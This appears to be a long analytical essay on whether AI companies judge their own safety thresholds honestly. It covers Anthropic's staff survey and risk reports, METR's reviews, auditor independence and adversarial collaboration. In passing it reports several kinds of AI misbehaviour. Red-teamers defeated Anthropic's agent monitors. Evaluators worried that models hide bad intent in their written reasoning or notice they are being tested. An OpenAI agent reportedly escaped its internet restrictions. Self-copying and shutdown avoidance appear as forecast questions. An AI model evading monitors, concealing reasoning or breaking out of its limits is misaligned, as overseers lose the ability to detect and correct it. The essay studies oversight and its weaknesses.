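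Anthropic then contacted the five respondents who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarized the result as 0 of 16. It had not fixed a cut-off for the survey, saying only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" about a model that had crossed the threshold. People could disagree about whether five out of 16 is many.

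There was reason to follow up, since several of the five had given seemingly inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But asking only one side to reconsider biases the result, even without any pressure. Suppose 20 people split evenly between "yes" and "no", and two on each side ticked the wrong box because they misread the question. If someone contacts only those who answered "yes", the two mistaken ones switch, and the result becomes eight "yes" and twelve "no". Contacting everyone would have corrected all four mistakes and left the result at ten each.

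METR found further problems when it reviewed the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, so the 0 of 16 figure was inaccurate. Summaries of the follow-up conversations gave METR no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research.

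Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Its earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included other staff, who gave lower estimates of how much the model helped them. The change was reasonable, since heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. However, as Anthropic acknowledged, people who seldom use a model may not know what it can do. If it had surveyed both groups, readers could have seen how much the result depended on who was asked.

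In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down. He was alarmed that the company had gone ahead based on a staff survey, though he considered every other company's system worse.

In Anthropic's defense, it published the original split of eleven, three and two, and outsiders could not have made these criticisms without it. It also said the model was in a "gray zone". Anthropic had little to gain from misreading the survey, because crossing this lower threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. When it released the previous model, it had promised to write a report to that standard for every more capable model, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment. Karnofsky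 was worried about the higher thresholds, whose requirements Anthropic had not met in advance.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework leaves similar room for judgment, because OpenAI bases its final decision only partly on test scores. The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced this publicly and remained more protective than the rival. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, it showed that it would declare a threshold crossed when doing so called for more safeguards, although the rating also advertised the model's power.

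Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses early-warning tests, with alerts set below the dangerous level so that the company has time to prepare before a model reaches it. This reduces the pressure on the decision, because an alert calls for preparation, not an immediate halt. But Google DeepMind also presented some of its safeguards as recommendations to the industry, and said they would do much less good if other companies didn't adopt them.

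Both companies had therefore made some safeguards depend on what their rivals do before Anthropic published version 3.0. That version brought Anthropic closer to its competitors' practice, which makes the change less surprising but doesn't make any of the three frameworks more binding.

### A threshold that could work

In a better version of the Opus 4.6 survey, the company might announce the rules before anyone has used the new model. It would draw 40 technical staff by lot from all its research groups, give them two weeks with the model, and ask each to estimate the probability that it could replace an entry-level researcher. The company would treat the threshold as crossed if the median estimate was above 10% or if fewer than 30 people replied. Someone with no part in the launch would follow up with a random sample of respondents, whatever they answered, and the company would publish both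 the first and final answers.

The rule about missing replies matters because wishes influence judgment most when evidence is ambiguous. Counting unclear results as failures gives a company a reason to pay for better tests, whereas counting them as passes would let it gain by keeping its tests unclear. Anthropic counted an unclear result as a failure with ASL-3 in 2025.

The consequence of crossing a threshold should be severe enough to matter, but not so severe that everyone knows the company won't carry it out. A two-month delay and a named safeguard would be more believable than an indefinite pause while rivals continue. The company can also do much of the required work in advance, as Anthropic did by writing its sabotage report regardless of the survey results. If the consequence is more severe, such as a long halt, someone outside the company probably needs to interpret the result.

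Tests also become too easy as models improve. A company should publish a replacement before models start to pass the old test routinely. Otherwise it will have to choose the new test when a strict one could delay a launch it has already planned.

### When the rules change just before they apply

Suppose 10% of companies that follow the evidence would weaken a rule in the months before it was due to bind them, compared with 40% of companies that follow their incentives. A late weakening then has a diagnostic value of 0.25, and an observer who began with even odds should put the chance that the company follows the evidence at 20%. But if the company can produce a proposal for the same change dated a year earlier, and companies that follow the evidence are, say, twice as likely as the others to have one, the chance rises to 33%.

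Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research several times in 2026.

| Date | The threshold for automated research | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Opus 4.6 falls short, but later models will probably cross soon |
| February 24 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | The new rule replaces both earlier research thresholds |
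| August | Updated again | The latest risk report lists the change |
| November 9–10 | AI help doubles the pace of progress | Mythos 5.2 falls short, but the company has met the threshold on expected progress |

Karnofsky says he began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before the Opus 4.6 survey, so the survey can't have been the original reason. Anthropic was also open about the fact that the old rules might soon have become burdensome. It said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and its leadership thought there was a reasonable chance they would do so within two years. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have looked much worse. He is right that an early change deserves more trust than one made after a bad result. Anthropic also kept its existing protections, as GovAI points out, which counts in its favor.

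This better explains why Anthropic gave up the implied pause than why it dropped the entry-level threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required little more of the company, because it had already promised the main safeguard. Anthropic could have kept the threshold and announced when a model crossed it, which would have given the public a clear warning. Instead, it removed the threshold in the same month that it predicted its next models would probably cross it.

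Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the August risk report lists changes to the thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons. A company that revises its rules this often should apply the old version alongside the new one for at least the next model, and publish both results. Anthropic could still do this for Mythos 5.2 by asking a random sample of its staff the February question. If most now say the model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic has passed its old threshold without having to announce it.

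## External red teams and evaluators

A company that sets a threshold in advance still has to decide whether its model has crossed it, and Anthropic's survey of its own staff was ambiguous enough to allow an optimistic interpretation. An outsider could make that decision instead, or at least check it. But outsiders can be biased too, especially if the company chooses them, pays them or gives them office space.

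### Red teams, evaluators and auditors

A red team attacks a system to find its failures. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities.

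Evaluators and auditors do different jobs that support different conclusions, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluator measures something, such as the length of task a model can complete, but the measurement doesn't establish how much danger is too much. An auditor checks a claim against an agreed standard, as an accountant checks a set of accounts, and AI companies have few such standards. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or skill.

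Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't make standardized, clearly falsifiable claims about risk, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Much of what is called auditing in AI is therefore an expert's opinion of a company's argument.

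In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of audit, ranked by how little the auditor takes on trust. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and say the top two are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organizations that would carry out such audits, which gives them an interest in more auditing but no obvious reason to understate what auditors can already do.

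### Four questions about independence

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Money is only part of the problem, however. It helps to ask four questions about any arrangement:

- Who chooses the evaluator? A company that chooses can look for a lenient one.
- Who pays? An evaluator who needs the next contract has a reason to please.
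- Who controls access? An evaluator can't report a test result that nobody showed them.
- Who decides what is published? A company can bury an honest finding, or delay it until after a launch.

An evaluator may be only partly independent of a company. For example, a university professor who takes no money from the company may still need its permission to see the model. Researchers in other fields have studied in some detail the effects of letting organizations choose and pay their own evaluators.

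### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. The researchers left about half the plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

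Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to better auditors.

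Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central pool and repeat measurements together, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Much of the misreporting under the old system was also deliberate. An AI evaluator who interprets an unclear result too favorably may not realize it, unlike an auditor who writes down a figure without measuring anything. Repeating the measurement would expose the error in either case.

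### Experts who know which side hired them

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of the same four offenders and score each offender on two standard measures of risk. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

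Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, on a checklist of psychopathic traits. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without bias. The gaps were smaller on the other measure, which relies more on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. That fits Kunda's finding that wishes have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous.

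The experts read a file and said how dangerous its subject was, which is very close to an AI evaluator's task. The result also agrees with the laboratory study of auditors, who were more lenient when they imagined working for the company. The experts' pay didn't depend on their scores, so a fund that changed only who pays evaluators might not remove the bias, because it would also matter whom evaluators thought they were working for.

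### Drug trials and their sponsors

A sponsor can influence a result even when the researchers' work is sound. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. The review was for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a drug worked, about 64% of the manufacturer's would.

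The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). A reader who checked only for careful methods would therefore have missed the difference. Sponsors can compare their drug with a weak rival, choose doses that favor their own drug, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. But the comparison between sponsored and other studies is observational, and manufacturers may just pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work.

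An AI company can influence a safety evaluation even if every test the evaluator runs is sound. For example, it could agree to tests for chemical weapons risks but not to tests of its monitoring, or it could supply an older version of the model.

### METR inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's four assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use Anthropic's internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. METR may tell readers whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

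These terms are better than the ones they replaced. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, came out later the same month under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto could make a reviewer cautious before the company sees the draft.

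In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works inside the company on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most near a launch, because a warning published after a model goes on sale can't affect the decision to sell it.

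The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with that of the Gujarat auditors.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Mostly METR's donors |
| Who controls access? | The law requires an audit | The law requires an audit | Anthropic |
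| Who receives the findings? | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

METR's funding is its strongest point. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could financially withstand losing a company's goodwill. METR does say that AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

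But METR depends on companies for access. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. Any company could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for strong working relationships with companies influenced METR's decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An editor might have cut the same claims for the same reasons, but it would be worrying if flattering claims didn't have to meet the same standard.

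Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last objection is the hardest to answer. The social ties are a reason to check METR's work, but they don't show which way its staff lean, since friends inside a company can also pass on worries. Even with these ties, access to company staff can be limited. METR managed to interview only one employee before publishing its first review of Anthropic. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that touched on their contacts with METR, may have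 made other employees more careful about whom they talk to.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began its first review in August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a draft arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as corrupting safety research or inserting a hidden weakness into code. METR read the unredacted draft and a critique by another Anthropic team, and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. One of the company's answers turned out to be wrong, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

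METR asked whether training might have taught the models to hide bad intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic reads to see what a model is doing. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the models to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider without access to unpublished material would have had no reason to ask.

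An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of them, though METR also found new ones. METR still thought that Opus 4 could be reasoning towards bad ends without writing any of it down, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It called several of the supporting claims weak and doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch subtle misbehavior, partly because the model might have known it was being tested. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) also accepted the rating for automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only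 the evidence in Anthropic's report.

In several cases, METR accepted Anthropic's risk rating but criticized the argument for it. Its agreement is useful evidence about the models but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company that always says "low" will be right whenever the risk is low. METR also relied partly on weeks of safe public use, which nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

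Anthropic's mistakes are more informative. Its wrong answer about training and its later survey summary, which counted a missing answer as a "no", both made its models look safer than the evidence warranted. If an honest company's mistakes favor it half the time and a biased company's 80% of the time, two favorable mistakes out of two are 2.6 times as likely from the biased company (0.64/0.25). However, METR was looking for reasons the risk might be higher than Anthropic said. A reviewer doing this will mostly find mistakes that favor the company, even if the company makes just as many in the other direction.

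### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest published disagreement concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the danger from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

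Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR was able to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

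In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra hadn't worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted evidence, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) she read the public version as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

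The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter in itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Measurements that imprecise can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so a company that reports "less than two" has chosen which side to report. The public version also left out doubts that Anthropic had expressed in private. That omission is a warning sign, although Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to keep its exact rate of progress from rivals.

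It isn't obvious that Anthropic wanted to be below the threshold, since crossing it no longer implied a pause. In early November the company wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the November 10 filing it said it had. METR's review came out between the two filings and may have prompted the change, though Anthropic also had its own data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions didn't hide an unwelcome conclusion, since METR freely reported that progress had roughly doubled, but the public had to trust METR's reading of data that, by its own account, people could interpret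 in several ways.

METR's record gives some reason for that trust. Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed. METR's donors may be more willing to give after alarming news than after dull news, but an evaluator that publicly changes its mind has at least shown that it responds to evidence.

### Welcome and unwelcome findings

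If a red team gets past a company's safeguards in an afternoon, the company may have been careless, rushed or facing a very hard problem, or it may not have wanted to know that the safeguards were weak. The flaw alone doesn't show which. An investigator can learn more from what the company does next, particularly whether it is as suspicious of good findings as of bad ones.

An evaluator inside the company could keep a log to find out. When a finding arrives, and before anyone at the company responds, the evaluator writes down what it is and whether it would help or hinder what the company wants to do. A finding that a model is dangerous is usually unwelcome, but it may be welcome to a company that has decided to withhold the model and advertise its power. The evaluator then records whether the company asked for a rerun, what the rerun showed, how long the company took to accept the finding,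 and whether it changed a decision. After a year, part of the log might look like this invented example:

| | 30 welcome findings | 30 unwelcome findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the company asked to rerun | 6 | 24 |
| Reruns that overturned the finding | 2 | 3 |
| Median time before the company accepted or rejected it | 3 days | 24 days |

The company might say that it reruns unwelcome findings more often because they are more often wrong. That explanation looks doubtful in this example, because reruns overturned one in eight of the unwelcome findings and one in three of the welcome ones. But only six welcome findings were rerun, and two reversals out of six are too few to settle the question. The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of the welcome findings that the company accepted without question. That sample would also catch mistakes that nobody at the company had a reason to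 look for.

It is reasonable for a report of a serious flaw to get more work than a report that all is well, because someone has to fix the flaw. The log should therefore separate the time the company spends doubting a finding from the time it spends acting on it. A company that accepts a finding within a day and takes a month to fix the flaw is behaving very differently from one that disputes the finding for a month.

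Staff who know about the log could raise their doubts in conversation instead of asking for a formal rerun. Evaluators with employee-like access could notice this more easily than outsiders who receive a finished report. Even they would learn little about tests the company decided against before they arrived, so the log should also list any test the evaluator proposed and the company refused, with the company's reason.

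### What the law requires

American law does little so far to settle the four questions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the new statutes. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risks independently audited every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name a body to approve them. California's SB 813, passed in September, creates a state process for approving evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use an approved evaluator. Bills in Congress would both require assessments and create federal licensing for the assessors, but none had become law by early December.

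An Illinois audit therefore probably addresses concerns about who pays the auditor better than concerns about who chooses the auditor. A developer that can pick its own auditor can avoid strict ones even if every auditor is financially independent. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

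### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

The reform in Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an administrator they don't control could assign evaluators to them. The money would be easy to find. METR's $71 million is less than ten hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Members of both groups often share friends and ideas about AI risk, which the paper warns is a "monoculture". Choosing evaluators at random from this pool would stop a company from picking the most lenient one, but it wouldn't remove an opinion that nearly all of them share. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fund that began assigning evaluators now might well send the same people to the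 same companies, though those evaluators would at least know that the company couldn't replace them.

Assignment could also make evaluations worse for a while, because a new team may not know which questions to ask until it has learned how the company trains and monitors its models. The fund could assign teams for fixed terms of two or three years and have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of their judgments, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Repeat checks use fewer experts than a second full evaluation. They also protect against evaluators growing too friendly with the companies they evaluate, a risk that would remain even if someone else paid them.

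Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for AI evaluators than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer who put a probe in a chimney learned nothing a rival would want. An evaluator at an AI company may see how it trains its best models, and each additional evaluator could leak this or be hacked. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably object to admitting an outside evaluator whose security is weaker than its own, though it could also use that objection to keep out a critic.

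Kalkar and colleagues would deal with this by giving the full findings only to the company and a public oversight body. Everyone else would learn the result, what the evaluator tested and what it couldn't assess. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Under this system, officials could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment without Anthropic's rivals seeing it. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to be free to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company that withheld its data would then have to explain an inconclusive verdict, and couldn't present the lack of bad findings as a pass.

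## Adversarial collaboration between a company and its critics

When METR questioned Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, the measurements already existed. Neither side could show that it would have interpreted them in the same way if they had come out differently. An adversarial collaboration avoids this problem, because the two sides design the test together before anyone knows the result. They go through five steps:

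1. They agree on the exact claim in dispute.
2. Each side writes down the result it expects and the results that would change its mind.
3. They choose a test that either side could lose. If both expect the same result, the test can't help to settle who is right.
4. They name a neutral arbiter, who rules on disagreements about the method and keeps the data.
5. They publish the result jointly, with separate comments if they still disagree.

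Speakers in a debate try to persuade an audience and, unlike the parties to an adversarial collaboration, never have to say what would change their minds. Peer reviewers usually get involved after the authors have chosen their methods and seen their results. After a red team finds a failure, the company can still decide whether it matters. Pre-registration is closer to adversarial collaboration, which adds an opponent with a strong motive to find loopholes in the plan.

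METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had some of these features, but METR was checking an argument the company had already written.

### A dispute about the word "and"

Adversarial collaboration got its name and best-known rules from psychology. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried to settle a dispute over a question about a fictional woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

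Daniel Kahneman thought people made this mistake because Linda resembles their picture of a feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of them had misread the question. In "we invited friends and colleagues", "and" covers everyone in either group, and people might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. He proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the mistake would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

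The researchers gave separate groups of students one of two descriptions and asked how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it. In the first experiment, each student also estimated how many were high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a version with no extra category, and Kahneman proposed one with five extra categories.

| Experiment | Average estimate, bank tellers | Average estimate, Hertwig's phrase | Whose prediction held |
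|---|---|---|---|
| One extra category | 25 | 40 | Kahneman's |
| No extra category | 21 | 22 | Hertwig's |
| Five extra categories | 14 | 23 | Kahneman's |

Nobody had expected the extra categories to matter so much. Kahneman said the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out Hertwig's explanation, but admitted the second was a complete surprise. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, but still thought it explained the second experiment. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later ran a replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, and found no support for his explanation.

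Mellers and colleagues drew up rules from the experience. The arbiter records how each side would interpret an unwelcome result, so that nobody can misremember it. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other. This last rule would matter a great deal if one side were a company, which might otherwise suppress a bad result by withdrawing.

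The method was older than they thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), they apologized to Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had worked with Edwin Locke in 1988 to settle a dispute about goal-setting in much the same way.

### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how a network of neurons influences itself, and locate it mainly towards the back of the brain.

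For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Then 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and invented symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while neutral teams recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. The theorists took no part in collecting or analyzing the data.

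Both theories did well on some predictions and badly on others. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed that pattern, though electrodes in visual areas did. The other camp had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the picture, but researchers found only brief synchrony.

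Neither camp gave up its theory. In their section of the published discussion, supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim. They suggested that the synchrony test might have failed because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the researchers had loosened an agreed rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged both points but reported that the stricter rule gave similar results. Workspace theorists have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness.

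Losing a prediction doesn't always require giving up the theory behind it, so these responses aren't necessarily excuses. The experiment tested proposals about where and when consciousness arises in the brain. As Ferrante and colleagues warned, a theorist could change those proposals and keep the mathematical core. The complaint about electrodes is harder to assess. Both camps had agreed beforehand that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available, so the objection would have been more convincing before the results. On the other hand, supporters of integrated information theory named a further experiment, with denser recordings in monkeys, that might show they were wrong, which people who are only making excuses seldom do. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published a plan for tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and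 integrated information theories of consciousness*.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations rarely changed sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. About a third said that someone had changed their beliefs, and one remarked that people "just open [their minds] a little wider". None said that the results had favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Many of the results were mixed, and scholars who had lost may have been less willing to answer the survey. Even so, the fact that nobody admitted losing suggests that motivated reasoning can persist after a carefully designed test.

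### Forecasts of catastrophe

No experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity, so people who disagree about it have to look for earlier signs. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about this risk and 11 skeptics in April and May 2023. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped find the worried participants, all of whom were specialists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events.

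For eight weeks, the skeptics and the worried participants read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant spent 31. They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
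|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussions don't account for all of this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public to recent advances in AI. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

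Participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and divide the two groups. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried, even if she is open to evidence. If she thought there was a 10% chance that some discovery would raise her estimate to 1%, that possibility alone would account for her entire 0.1% (0.10 × 0.01).

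The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

Few of these disputes are settled, because most of the questions resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited the skeptics from a 2022 tournament that provides some evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Superforecasters in that tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. A follow-up that September found that both groups had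 badly underestimated progress, according to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry by You On AI.

That supports the worried group's view of how fast AI would improve, but not necessarily its view of whether AI would be deadly. The skeptics had said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, but that is much less alarming than an agent copying itself and resisting shutdown.

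Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason the two groups did not agree. They also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This could reflect loyalty or sensible deference to people they trust.

### A trial of one company claim

An adversarial collaboration between a company and its critics is more likely to succeed if they choose a narrow claim that a test can settle in months. For example, a company that wants to sell a new model might claim that the model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon, while its critics claim that it does.

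The sides first have to make the claim precise. They might define a novice as someone with no laboratory training, and compare what novices can do with the model's help to what they can do with an ordinary internet connection. They would test the model with its safeguards off, because the dispute is about what it can do. Whether the safeguards hold is a separate question for a red team. The arbiter would choose a harmless laboratory task that requires skills comparable to those needed for the dangerous one, and would keep the details confidential.

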